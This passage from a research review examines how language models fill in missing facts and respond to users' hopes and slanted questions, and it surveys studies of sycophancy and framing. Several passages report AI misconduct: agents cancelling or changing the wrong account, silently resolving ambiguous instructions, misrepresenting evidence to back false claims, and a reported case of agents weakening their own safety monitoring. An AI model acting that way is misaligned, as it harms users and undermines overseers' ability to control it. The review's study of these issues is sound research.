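Recent models do ask questions in some settings. *Asking but Missing* (2026) found that, with data queries, every model it tested asked at least one question for most prompts. The questions were usually about decisions that really were open, but models varied a good deal in how many of the open decisions they asked about. Most questions asked the user to confirm or correct an assumption the model had already made. "I'm assuming you gave written notice, is that right?" would be a question of this type. It lets the tenant correct the model, but it also suggests an answer to her.

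Models from different companies also handle missing facts differently. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models carry out 86 everyday tasks with a simulated user they could question. GPT and Claude models, apart from some smaller ones, tended to state their assumptions. Qwen and Google models more often filled in missing information without asking or saying so. A user who relies on buses could, for example, book a room around a travel plan that assumes a car. When asked how to limit a child's tablet use automatically, Claude asked which device the child had, while GPT gave instructions for several devices. GPT's reply resembles the one that tells the tenant what happens with and without valid notice.

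These habits can be hard to change. Song and colleagues instructed two of Google's Gemma 4 models to handle missing information in the way they did least often. The larger model went from using that approach in 1.6% of cases to 11.6%, while the smaller one stayed at 1.6%. Models' reports of their own habits are also unreliable. They matched what the models usually did on only about half of the 23 behaviours in the study.

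### Silent assumptions in code

Code is a good place to look for gap-filling because a program has to do something definite. In Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, a choice in generated code is an implicit assumption if it meets three conditions:

- The prompt doesn't state it.
- The code behaves as if it holds.
- A different choice would also satisfy the prompt, but would make the program behave differently.

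The assumption that the tenant gave valid notice would pass the same test, with advice in place of code.

Wu's examples include a request to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o's solution returned the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers, stopped at the first pair, and returned an empty list if there was no pair. The request specified none of this. Code like that can pass its tests and still not do what the programmer wanted.

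AssumptionMiner exposes such choices in three steps. First, it gives a language model the prompt and the code, and has it list every decision that the prompt did not require, with a realistic alternative to each. The model returns a record of each decision, which the programmer can confirm or change. Next, the system links each record to the code it concerns by searching the program's syntax tree, a map of its structure, for parts that share keywords with the record, then narrowing long matches to the relevant lines. Finally, if the programmer changes a decision, such as the use of a weak method for storing passwords, the system rewrites only the linked code. This works less well when one change requires others elsewhere in the program.

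Wu tested the system on 180 programming tasks with ambiguous prompts. The code contained 676 annotated assumptions, an average of 3.8 per task, and every task had at least two. Because the prompts were ambiguous, the average doesn't show how common assumptions are in everyday programming. Some assumptions were about what the programmer wants, such as the form of the output, and others were about facts in the data, such as whether a list can be empty. In 86% of the tasks, there was at least one assumption about the code's input.

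Finding these assumptions automatically is still difficult. A combination of open models scored 0.816 on a measure where 1 means finding every assumption and adding no false ones. When a match also had to describe the same decision as the human-readable reference, the best score was 0.66. A model that lists its assumptions for the user may therefore leave out an important one.

### Permission as an unstated premise

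An agent that can act for a user may also have to assume that it has permission. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that only one reservation fits the name. If there are two, the user has not said which one the agent may cancel. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of assumption as a *presupposition*, a premise that a request relies on without stating it. In conversation, people usually accept such premises unless somebody objects, and for an agent, a search result that shows two reservations can serve as the objection.

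Zhao and colleagues hold that an agent may act only if it has dealt with every claim that the act relies on. It can do so by seeing that the claim is true, by getting the user's answer to a question about it, or by telling the user about it while the act can still be undone. They then kept the request the same and varied what the search returned, across 16 tasks with an irreversible action. They ran 36 earlier agents and three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The percentages show how often the agents acted:

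| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two matches, and a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two matches, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The earlier agents often acted on the record in front of them even when the search count included another match. Most could report the count when asked about it separately, so they too recognised a problem without responding to it. When the count included a second match, the newest models always opened that record and then never acted. But they did act when the search gave no sign of a second match, and better judgement alone can't prevent that. Zhao and colleagues prove that if nothing an agent can look up distinguishes two situations, it will act equally often in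 both before it asks its first question.

Agents can change the wrong customer's account when a search tool hides other matches. Researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop whose search tool returned only the first match. When the wrong customer came first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth.

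The same study also varied what the user said. In one set of tasks, the user asked the agent to delete a folder or do something similar, sometimes adding that it was empty. When the search result showed one item inside, earlier agents went ahead 67% of the time if the user had not mentioned the contents, but only 28% if the user had said it was empty. The false statement seems to have prompted them to check. Yet when the user said there was only one reservation and the search found two, the rate of going ahead rose from 65% to 78%. These comparisons have a control, but the user expresses a belief rather than a hope, and the fact is no longer missing because the search result contradicts that belief.

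Agents can also resolve an ambiguity without telling the user. In case studies from *AgentAbstain* (2026), a Claude Opus model took "finalize" to mean saving a message rather than sending it. This was harmless, but it left the user unaware that there had been a choice. In another, a model went ahead with an instruction even though its broken grammar showed that something was missing.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation but suggested over-persistence as a possible cause, so the agents may have favored the interpretation that helped them finish the task rather than one the user hoped for.

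### Rates without a direction

These measurements show whether a model fills a gap, but not whether it favours the version a user would like. A model that assumes the dog weighs 10 kilograms and one that assumes 30 both fail to abstain, although the second recommends three times the dose. AbstentionBench also includes questions about social stereotypes that leave out the deciding detail, and a model gets the same abstention score whether its answer follows the stereotype or goes against it. Wu's records show which alternative the code adopted, but the example prompts don't indicate which one the programmer would prefer.

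The rates also can't be assumed to hold for users who express a hope. A model could ask for the date of the tenant's notice when she seems to have no preference, and skip the question once she has said what she hopes to hear. Suppose that, without a stated hope, it assumes something about the notice in 20% of its replies and asks about it in the rest. Her hope could then change the share of replies that assume valid notice by at most 20 percentage points if the model kept asking as often, but by more if it asked less often.

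## Test designs that separate the effect of a user's hope from a neutral inference

To test whether a user's hope changes how a model fills in a missing fact, researchers need prompts that differ only in that hope. This is difficult because a sentence that expresses a hope can also give the model evidence or suggest an answer.

### Six versions of the deposit question

One approach is to describe a dispute in the third person and add a sentence about who is asking. In every version, a tenant told her landlord she was leaving, the contract requires 30 days' written notice, and the deposit depends on whether she gave it. The added sentence identifies the user as the tenant, who hopes to get the deposit back, the landlord, who hopes to keep it, or a law student with no stake in the dispute. Each user is paired with two forms of the description, one that leaves out when and how the tenant gave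 notice and one that adds that she handed over a letter 45 days before she left.

Researchers would send each version to a model many times and count the replies that treat the notice as valid. The results might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

| Who asks | Details of notice missing | Valid notice stated |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | 60% | 97% |
| Law student | 45% | 95% |
| Landlord | 30% | 93% |
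| Tenant minus landlord | 30 points | 4 points |

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every reply treats the notice as either valid or invalid. A real test would also count replies that ask for the date or cover both cases.

When the details are missing, the directional shift is 30 percentage points. Some of that shift may have another cause. A model might raise more legal doubts whenever a landlord is asking, even when the prompt states that the notice was valid. Such habits account for 4 points, as the right-hand column shows, which leaves 26 points specific to the missing details. Measured against the law student's replies, each hope accounts for half of the 30 points.

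### Percentage points or log-odds

The 4-point difference may be small only because percentages have little room to differ near 100%. Log-odds allow for this by stretching the scale near 0% and 100%. When the details are missing, the odds that a reply treats the notice as valid are 60 to 40 for the tenant and 30 to 70 for the landlord, so the tenant's odds are 3.5 times as high. When the prompt states that the notice was valid, the odds are 97 to 3 for the tenant and 93 to 7 for the landlord, a ratio of 2.4. The natural logarithms of these two ratios are 1.25 and 0.89, so the shift specific to the missing details is only about 0.36 on this scale.

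Percentage points show how many more users would receive the answer they hoped for because a fact was missing. Log-odds are better for testing whether the user's hope has a stronger influence when a fact is missing, or about the same influence but changes more answers because they were less certain to begin with. Researchers should choose the scale before seeing the results, since these results could be reported as either a large effect or almost none.

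The log-odds result is also fragile. If 98% of the tenant's replies in the right-hand column treated the notice as valid instead of 97%, the difference would fall from 0.36 to −0.05. With 100 replies to each version, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points for the difference in percentages and 0.77 for the difference in log-odds, so the 26 points would be clear evidence of an effect but the 0.36 would be indistinguishable from zero. It would take about 1,700 replies to each version for 0.36 just to reach the edge of statistical significance. A less certain fact, such as a neighbour who remembers seeing the tenant hand over a letter at about the right time, would help by keeping the percentages further from 100%, although part of the gap would remain.

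### What silence can reveal

Subtracting one column from the other assumes that an unbiased model would give the tenant and the landlord the same answer. It might not, because leaving out the same fact can be evidence for different conclusions depending on who is asking.

Economists have studied what buyers should infer when a seller leaves out a fact. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and can't lie about it. If a label gives no number, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", they should conclude that the box holds exactly six. Buyers assume the worst consistent with what the seller has disclosed, so the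 seller does best to disclose everything. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches a similar result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't misreport them. If communication is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism".

By the same reasoning, a tenant with a dated letter would usually mention it, and a landlord who received notice only a week before the tenant left would usually mention that. Suppose that 70% of tenants give valid notice. Among tenants who ask for advice, 60% of those with valid notice mention the details, as do 10% of those without it. If a tenant doesn't mention the details, the probability that her notice was valid falls from 70% to 51%. Suppose also that 60% of landlords mention the details when the notice was invalid, and 10% do when it was valid. If a landlord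 doesn't mention them, the probability that the notice was valid rises from 70% to 84%.

On these invented figures, a neutral reasoner would be more inclined to treat the notice as valid when the landlord asks, but the model in the table is less inclined to. Even a model that gave both users the same answers would be favouring whoever asked, so zero shift isn't always the right standard.

A tenant's silence is probably much weaker evidence than a seller's. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises later work in which silence reveals less, either because disclosure is costly or because the audience can't tell whether the silent party knows the fact. A tenant may not realise the date matters, or may expect the model to ask for it. She also has less reason than a seller to hide bad news, because she wants advice about her position.

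Researchers could remove most of this problem by making it clear that neither side knows the fact, so that their silence is not evidence about it. For example, they could state in every version that the tenant's brother dealt with a letting agent on her behalf, and that neither she nor the landlord has found out when or how he gave notice.

### Holding a model to its own probabilities

Another approach is to ask the model how strong it takes the evidence to be, and then check whether its conclusions follow. BASIL, the method Atwell and colleagues developed, does this by asking for several probabilities separately. For an outcome X and a piece of evidence E, the model estimates:

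- the prior, which is the probability of X before the evidence;
- the two likelihoods, which are the probabilities of seeing E if X is true and if X is false;
- the posterior, which is the probability of X given E.

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior that the model should have reported if its other estimates were right:

P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × (1 − P(X))]

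Suppose a model assigns a 50% probability to a tenant having given valid notice, and is then shown an email in which the landlord thanks the tenant for letting him know. If the model puts the probability of such an email at 60% when notice was valid and 20% when it wasn't, its estimate that notice was valid should rise to 75%.

Atwell and colleagues compare the posteriors a model gives when the prompt includes no opinion, a third party's opinion, or the user's opinion. The table shows the shifts in log-odds. For the last column, they asked each question five times with some randomness in the answers, instead of once with no randomness.

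| Model | Third party's opinion added | User in place of third party | User in place of third party, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 0.079 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 | 0.163 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 | 0.523 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 | 0.350 |

Every shift in the last two columns is towards the user's opinion and statistically significant, but the sizes differ greatly. From a starting point of 50%, a shift of 0.069 would take Claude Haiku 4.5 to 52%, while 1.163 would take Llama 3.2 1B to 76%. The size also depends on the method of asking, since sampling five times cut the shift for Llama 3.2 1B by more than two-thirds but increased it for Claude Haiku 4.5.

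The researchers also measured how far each model's posterior was from the one Bayes' rule gives, and found that a shift towards the user can reduce this error by accident. In the deposit example, Bayes' rule gives 75%. If a model overreacts to the landlord's email and reports 85%, a user's opinion that moves it to 90% increases its error from 10 points to 15. If it underreacts and reports 60%, the same opinion might move it to 70%, which reduces its error from 15 points to 5. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Haiku 4.5's error rose by 0.032 where it had already overreacted and fell by 0.091 where it had underreacted. Reporting only the average error could therefore hide the bias or even make it look like an improvement.

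BASIL tests whether a model is consistent, so a model could start with an unreasonable prior and still pass. The Bayesian posterior also leaves out the opinion itself, so the error measure counts any response to an opinion as a mistake, although Atwell and colleagues hold that an opinion can be evidence. To adapt the method from beliefs to hopes, researchers could ask the model how likely a tenant would be to write such a message with and without valid notice, then compare its answer about whether there was valid notice with the posterior those estimates imply.

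Another test of consistency starts from the principle that rational reasoners can't predict which way they will change their minds. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) compared the beliefs models expressed at the start and end of their reasoning. The starting belief consistently predicted the change, so the models tended to become more convinced of what they had said first. The same test could use the user's hope as the predictor. If models reasoning about the tenant's notice regularly moved towards "valid" when she wanted her deposit back, and towards "invalid" when the landlord wanted to keep it, the hope would be affecting the reasoning itself.

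### Opposed prompts

A simpler design prompts the model in opposite directions and compares its answers. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, add a sentence such as "I think maybe it's A" or "I think it's not A" to the same question. Their score is

S = log10 [(share choosing A when nudged towards it + τ) / (share choosing A when nudged away from it + τ)]

where τ is one millionth and prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means that the nudge made no difference, and a score of 1 means that the model chose A ten times as often when nudged towards it.

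The study tested six models on 500 prompts from each of three sources. On Reddit posts that ask whether the writer behaved badly, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, which chose the reference answer about three times as often when nudged towards it. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged −0.059 on contested yes-or-no questions, and −0.35 when the user sounded certain. These negative scores mean that it chose an answer less often when the user favoured it, so the user's view still affected its answers.

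The largest scores need careful interpretation. When Mistral Large 3 had to choose the better of two answers, its score reached 5.97 for one type of nudge. A model that chose answer A 93% of the time when nudged towards it, and never when nudged away from it, would get almost exactly that score. With a larger τ, the same choices would give a much lower score.

The score also depends on which answer the researcher counts. In the deposit example, counting replies that treat the notice as valid gives a score of 0.30 with the details missing (60% against 30%) and 0.02 with valid notice stated (97% against 93%). Counting replies that treat it as invalid gives 0.24 with the details missing (70% against 40%) and 0.37 with valid notice stated (7% against 3%). The hope therefore seems to matter more with the details missing if the researcher counts "valid" replies, but less if the researcher counts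 "invalid" ones. The log-odds shift avoids this problem because it combines both ratios.

SWAY has no version of its prompts without a nudge, so its results can't show which nudge moved the model. Its questions call for a judgment and don't leave out a particular fact. Its nudges express beliefs. Bhalla and Gligorić treat such beliefs as social pressure when they come with no new content, while Atwell and colleagues treat them as possible evidence.

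Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, shows why tests need both directions. He had a user state opposite sides of a topic in separate conversations and ask Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether it agreed. The model agreed 90% of the time when the user said that books are better than movies, and disagreed about as often when the user said that movies are better, so it consistently favoured books. A test that used only the first statement would have counted that agreement as sycophancy. On seven of the 25 topics, including cats versus dogs, the model usually agreed with both sides, at an average rate of 93%.

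Buchan scores each topic by the lower of its two agreement rates. A model that answered at random would score 50% even though the user had no effect on it. Adding the two rates and subtracting 100 would give that model a score of zero. In the deposit example, 60% of replies suit the tenant and 70% suit the landlord, so this method gives a score of 30, which is exactly the shift in percentage points.

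Models can also respond to the wording of a question when nobody has expressed a hope. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the probability that, for example, a student passes an exam and, separately, that the student does not. The two answers should add up to 100. For 14 models, which the paper calls optimistic, the total was too high by between 4 and 17 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell short by 5 and 8 points, so they count as pessimistic.

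The totals don't fully support those labels. A total above 100 means that a model overrates whichever outcome the question names, and swapping the good and bad outcomes wouldn't change the total. Cho and Koshiyama also report the two probabilities separately, which better indicates optimism. The deposit test should therefore ask the same question in every version, preferably one that names both possibilities. The bias disappeared when the scenario stated the probability, so it arises when a model has to make its own estimate, as it does with a missing fact.

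In the same experiments, switching one added sentence about, for example, a founder's experience from unfavourable to favourable changed estimates by 21 points for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That is close to the 30-point shift in the deposit example. If the hopeful tenant also sounded organised and the landlord sounded careless, the model could treat those details as evidence, and they alone could produce a shift of this size.

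### Wording that changes along with the cue

Even carefully matched prompts can differ in ways their designers didn't intend. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found two such differences in SycEval, a test of whether models give way to a user's objection. SycEval had reported that models give way more often when the objection comes before their answer than when it comes after (62% against 57% on mathematics questions). But at two of the four strengths of objection, the early objection named a particular answer, while the late one only told the model that it was wrong.

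Gupta and colleagues added the missing condition, a late objection that names an answer. In five tests with three small open models, the models adopted the user's answer 14 to 49 points more often when the objection named it. When both the early and late objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five tests. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B adopted the user's answer 33 points less often after an early objection than after a late one.

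A test could easily confuse the effect of a user's hope with the effect of its wording. If one version says "I hope the notice was valid" and the neutral version doesn't mention validity, the model could answer "valid" because it just read the word. "I hope I get my deposit back" is safer because it doesn't name the answer, provided that every version then asks whether the notice was valid or invalid.

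The other problem was the position of the instruction on answer format. Gupta and colleagues took the instruction to reply with a single letter out of the user's objection and put it in the original question. On the same 36 questions, Qwen2.5-3B then gave way 19 points more often and Qwen3-4B 8 points less often. The wording of the instruction had also changed slightly, so they ran a test with free-form answers in which they moved an instruction without rewording it. Llama-3.1-8B then gave way 5 points less often, and Qwen3-4B showed no measurable change. The position of an instruction can therefore change which model looks more sycophantic.

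Restricting a model to very short answers also makes it harder to test how it handles missing facts. SWAY allows only one token, which is a word or part of a word, so a model couldn't ask when the tenant gave notice or explain that the answer depends on it. The model would have to guess, and the test would measure which way it guessed but not whether it would have guessed without that limit.

### When "no preference" is not neutral

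For a neutral control, researchers might keep the tenant as the user and have her say that she doesn't mind either way. A study of how models simulate people suggests that this may not work. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told models that a user either liked or disliked risk, then asked whether the user would choose a bright orange or a muted grey phone case. The user's attitude to risk should not matter here, but changing it often changed the models' answer.

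Stating a colour preference almost eliminated this effect. Across 477 test cases with five open models, changing an unrelated trait then moved the choice by more than 15 percentage points in at most 3.6% of cases. When the description said the user had no preference, the choice still moved that much in 38% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. Ren and colleagues call this difference the *neutrality gap*. If a user has no colour preference, the choice shouldn't change with their attitude to risk, though it need not be split evenly between the colours.

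In 515 of 800 comparisons, a model correctly reported at least 90% of the time that the user had no preference but still changed its choices, so asking the models whether they had understood didn't reveal the problem. Ren and colleagues traced most of the effect to the point where the model compares the options and draws on the description of the user again. A stated preference outweighs the description's influence, but a statement of no preference does little to reduce it.

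These models were predicting what a user would choose, not advising one, so the result may not apply to the deposit case. Even so, a model may associate tenants with wanting their deposits back, even when a tenant says she doesn't mind. The law student is a better control, and researchers could check it against a version with no sentence about the user. If these two neutral versions gave different results, researchers would be less sure how much each hope contributed. They could still measure the directional shift, because it compares the tenant with the landlord without using a neutral version.

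### Chance and grading errors

One reply to each version would not be enough, even if random variation between runs were removed by setting the model to always give its most likely answer. If the underlying rates of calling the notice valid were 60% and 55%, the model would call it valid for both users, which would hide the difference. If the rates were 52% for the tenant and 48% for the landlord, it would always say "valid" to the tenant and never to the landlord, making a 4-point difference look like 100. Gupta and colleagues drew 20 replies to each question. When they repeated one experiment from the start, the effect of naming an answer was 13.5 points, compared with 14.1 the first time.

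Collecting more replies to the same scenario can't replace testing more scenarios. In OptimismBench, differences between scenarios accounted for 24% of the variation in scores, compared with 35% for differences between models. A shift found only in a dispute about a deposit might come from how models write about landlords rather than from the user's hope. A convincing test would cover many kinds of missing facts, including some where the user hopes the answer is "no".

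A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that hopes have no effect, because the test may have been too small to detect one. Gupta and colleagues dealt with this by deciding in advance the largest effect they would count as negligible, then testing whether the data ruled out anything larger. Researchers who want to say that a model ignores users' hopes would need to do the same.

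Free-form replies add another source of error because a person or, often, another model has to decide whether each one treats the notice as valid. Gupta and colleagues had four people label 48 replies and compared their labels with the judge model's. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the judge's agreement with the majority was 0.70, and the people's average agreement with one another was 0.63. The judge was about as reliable as a person, but the people often disagreed with one another.

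Random grading errors can distort a comparison between the missing-fact and stated-fact versions. If a judge mislabels 10% of the replies of each kind in the deposit example, the shift specific to the gap falls from 26 percentage points to 21, but in log-odds it doubles from 0.36 to 0.72. The log-odds shift grows because a few wrong labels greatly reduce odds such as 97 to 3, which makes the shift with valid notice stated look much smaller.

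Errors that depend on the hope are more serious, because they could create a false shift in the results. A judge that reads the tenant's message may interpret a vague reply such as "you may well have a good case" as meaning that the notice was valid, and interpret an equally vague reply to the landlord as meaning that it wasn't. Hiding the user's message from the judge would help, but many replies would still reveal the hope by repeating it or addressing the user as a tenant. Researchers would need to compare the judge with human graders separately for each version, since an overall accuracy figure could hide errors in opposite directions.

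## Experiments that reverse the slant of a question

People often slant a question without saying what they hope. The tenant could ask "My notice was valid, wasn't it?" or "Was my notice invalid?" without mentioning her deposit. Several recent studies compare the same model's answers to questions with opposite slants. Most supply the relevant facts or ask about facts the model could know, so they measure the effect of wording, which may not match what the user hopes.

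### Opposite questions about the same medical trials

For *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) started from 368 Cochrane reviews, which summarise the clinical trials of a treatment. For each review they wrote pairs of questions with opposite slants, such as whether the treatment is safe for the condition and whether it is dangerous. They made 6,614 pairs, using 12 kinds of single question, a four-turn conversation and some plain-language versions. They put these to eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the same trial abstracts for both questions in a pair.

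Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each reply and labeled the direction of its conclusion. For example, the label might be that more patients improve with the treatment than with a placebo, that fewer do, that the numbers are the same, or that the matter is uncertain. Replies to opposed questions received the same label 72.0% of the time.

A model's conclusions differ in 28% of pairs when the question is reversed, but most of that disagreement also occurs when the question stays the same. Yun and colleagues put the positive question to each model twice, and the two replies agreed only 76.2% of the time. About 24 in 100 pairs therefore disagree with no change in wording, and reversing the slant adds about four more. Assuming that a repeated question always gets the same conclusion would have made the effect look almost seven times as large.

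The 4-point difference is statistically significant, but the calculation treats all pairs as independent. Each treatment appears in 16 pairs per model, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Plain language made no clear difference, with agreement of 71.9% for opposed questions and 75.5% for repeated ones.

The wording mattered most for the questions "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?", where X is a treatment and Y a condition. Yun and colleagues suggest that these questions rely more on the model to weigh the evidence. The negative version also assumes that the treatment is ineffective and asks only by how much, whereas "Is X dangerous for Y?" leaves the answer open.

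Slant had a larger effect in conversations than in single questions. The user first asked how effective or ineffective the treatment was, then reported praise or criticism from a friend and from people online. The user then asked the model to confirm that the treatment was safe or dangerous, and finally thanked it for recommending or discouraging the treatment. Agreement was 70.7% for opposed conversations and 78.4% for repeated ones. This gap of 7.7 points compares with 3.0 points for single questions. The gap widened as the conversation went on in most models, but not in GPT-5.1. The friend's report is also weak evidence about the treatment, and a model may build on its earlier answers, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily come from a growing tendency to please the user.

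Agreement rates also don't show which way the conclusions moved. Suppose that half the treatments work, and that a model is right 86% of the time after a positive question and 81% after a negative one, whether or not the treatment works. Agreement would be about 76% for repeated positive questions and 72% for opposed ones, almost exactly as in the study. Yet the model would conclude just as often under both slants that a treatment works. Now suppose that negative wording makes the model 5 points less likely to conclude that any treatment works, whether it does or not. Agreement would stay at 76% despite this shift. Reporting how often the models favoured the treatment under each slant would distinguish the two cases.

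The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, may have added errors of its own. It chose the right label 67% of the time on a related but harder task with five possible labels, and Yun and colleagues did not systematically check its labels against human ones.

### Questions that name an answer

Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, did record a direction, because experts had decided the correct answer to each case in advance. In one case, a user wants to sue a national chain over a branch that has closed, and asks which office to name in the claim. The experts classed this as a question about courts. A slanted prompt names either the right answer ("Is this a courts question?") or a wrong one ("Is this a consumer question?"), while the neutral version lists all the options. Nine open models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters answered such questions about law, medicine and finance.

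On multiple-choice questions, the models answered 55–62% correctly when the prompt was neutral, 70–90% when it favoured the right answer, and 48–62% when it favoured a wrong one. Two models did slightly better with a misleading prompt than with a neutral one. These ranges combine several kinds of slant and obscure large differences between models. When the question itself named an answer, Mistral 7B was right 88% of the time if that answer was correct and 28% if it was wrong. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 67% and 61%.

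Kim and colleagues also tried adding a misleading reason to the question, such as the user's dissatisfaction with the shop. This did much less harm than naming a wrong answer. But in their legal example, the question with the misleading reason still includes the right answer, courts, which may have offset the reason's effect.

No model answered every yes-or-no version of even one case correctly. This is a strict test, because each case had more than 54 such versions, and a model that was right 95% of the time on each one independently would pass only about 6% of cases. The models' average accuracy of 52–61% is more informative, since guessing would give about 50%.

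GPT-4.1 mini planned household tasks for a simulated robot. It completed 56% of the work with neutral instructions, 55% with a correct slant and 52% with an incorrect one. The effect was largest, at 6 points, when both a premise and the instruction's wording were slanted.

FramingQA has a proper control in its neutral multiple-choice version, but its cases contain the facts needed to answer, and it limited replies to 16 tokens. The results do support the concern that a model might answer "valid" just because the prompt contains the word.

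### Ways of stating a belief

Users can also slant a question by saying what they think the answer is. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 open models about 42,600 factual questions. They asked each question alone, with a correct opinion, and with an incorrect opinion, and they worded the opinions in 21 ways. Asking the question alone provided a baseline without a nudge, which SWAY lacked.

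Every model was most accurate when the user gave a correct opinion and least accurate when the user gave an incorrect one. Averaged over topics, a wrong opinion made models abandon a right answer 20% of the time, while a right opinion led them to correct a wrong answer 53% of the time. This difference would be expected if the models gave some weight to whether a suggestion was plausible instead of following users blindly.

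The most harmful wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which reduced accuracy by 29 percentage points to 28% when X was wrong. The next most harmful, which attributed the wrong answer to an unnamed expert, reduced it by 16 points. But the first wording could reasonably be a question about what the group thinks, and X would then be the correct reply. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may change the task.

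Claims about the user's expertise, authority over the model and expectations mattered little, with accuracy varying by at most 2 points between wordings within each group. One of the expectations, "Do not let me down with a wrong answer", expresses a wish for the right answer, whatever it is, which in Kunda's terms is an accuracy goal. None of the 21 wordings gives the user a directional goal, such as hoping that the answer is X.

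Opinions had more influence when the model knew less. Models abandoned correct answers most often on the hardest questions. An opinion also raised their confidence most on those questions and barely changed it on the easiest ones. If the same pattern extends to facts a model cannot know, such as the date of the tenant's notice, users' statements about those facts would have even more influence, and much of that influence would be reasonable.

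### Premises that a question takes for granted

The tenant could also ask "How do I make my landlord pay, now that I've given proper notice?" The question presupposes that the notice was valid, and a model that only explains how to claim the money accepts that premise. Researchers have mostly studied false presuppositions, which a model can either correct or build on.

In *Cancer-Myth* (2025), Zhu, Chen and colleagues tested this with 585 questions from invented cancer patients. Each question contained a false premise, and specialists checked the questions. A patient might ask how to manage at home, assuming that an advanced cancer can't be treated. No model, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, corrected the premise more than 43% of the time. The researchers deliberately kept questions that were difficult for models, so this doesn't mean that models miss most false premises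 in patients' questions.

Instructions to watch for false premises raised the best correction rate to 80%, but with them the model also objected to premises in 41% of 150 questions that doctors had found sound. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) traced this problem to the step where a model checks the premise. Even with web search, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 96% of the false premises in Cancer-Myth but accepted only 31% of the true ones. It tended to reject premises it couldn't confirm.

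That trade-off matters because most premises are true. Wang and colleagues read 100 questions from real conversations with chatbots and found a false premise in about 13%. At that rate, simply asking the model to answer gave better results overall than any of the methods for catching false premises.

Treating every unconfirmed premise as false would also cause trouble when facts are missing. A model can't confirm that the tenant gave valid notice, so it would assume she hadn't.

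For each of about 13,000 claims, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, wrote five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence that the claim is true. Models agreed with false claims more often as the requests became more insistent. When they reasoned before answering, they were 2–11% more accurate overall, but they still failed to challenge 26–42% of false claims, and 37–70% when the requests were most insistent.

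In the two most insistent versions, the user asks for a text that supports the claim, so some of the extra agreement may come from following that instruction. Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 replies in which two models supported false claims, along with the models' reasoning. In 43% of these, the model picked out supporting evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. This resembles the one-sided search for reasons that Kunda described in people, though here the model was defending a claim rather than filling in a missing fact.

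### Corrections that readers miss

A model can correct a premise and still leave the user believing it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models in five languages on requests that contained false statements. The requests were from a student who wanted search terms or study resources and a professor who wanted academic papers. The models objected to the false statement in 65.3% of replies, but often only indirectly, for example by calling it an oversimplification. In 29.4% of all replies, they mixed an objection with praise or confirmation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 60.1% of its replies.

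The researchers then showed replies to 300 speakers of English, German or Chinese, who rated how accurate each false statement was before and after reading the reply. Among English and German speakers, only an explicit refutation without any affirmation reliably lowered the ratings. Even after such a refutation, readers called the false statements inaccurate only 47% of the time in English and 44% in German. After indirect objections, the figure was 29% in both languages.

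Unlike in the other two groups, the Chinese speakers' ratings changed significantly only after replies that first affirmed the statement and then objected indirectly. Language may not be the reason, since the Chinese speakers also reported more education. In every language, the corrections were probably easier to miss because the replies to these requests were long, averaging 47 lines, and usually contained an objection in only two or three lines.

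These results affect how researchers should grade replies about missing facts. Suppose a model drafts the tenant a confident request for her deposit and mentions in passing that notice should normally be in writing. A grader might record that the model covered both cases, while the tenant reads the reply as a yes. If the model gave hopeful users the condition in a subordinate clause and neutral users the same condition in the first sentence, counting the replies that mention it would show no shift. Researchers could detect the difference by asking readers what the model concluded.

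### Fear and hope in a slanted question

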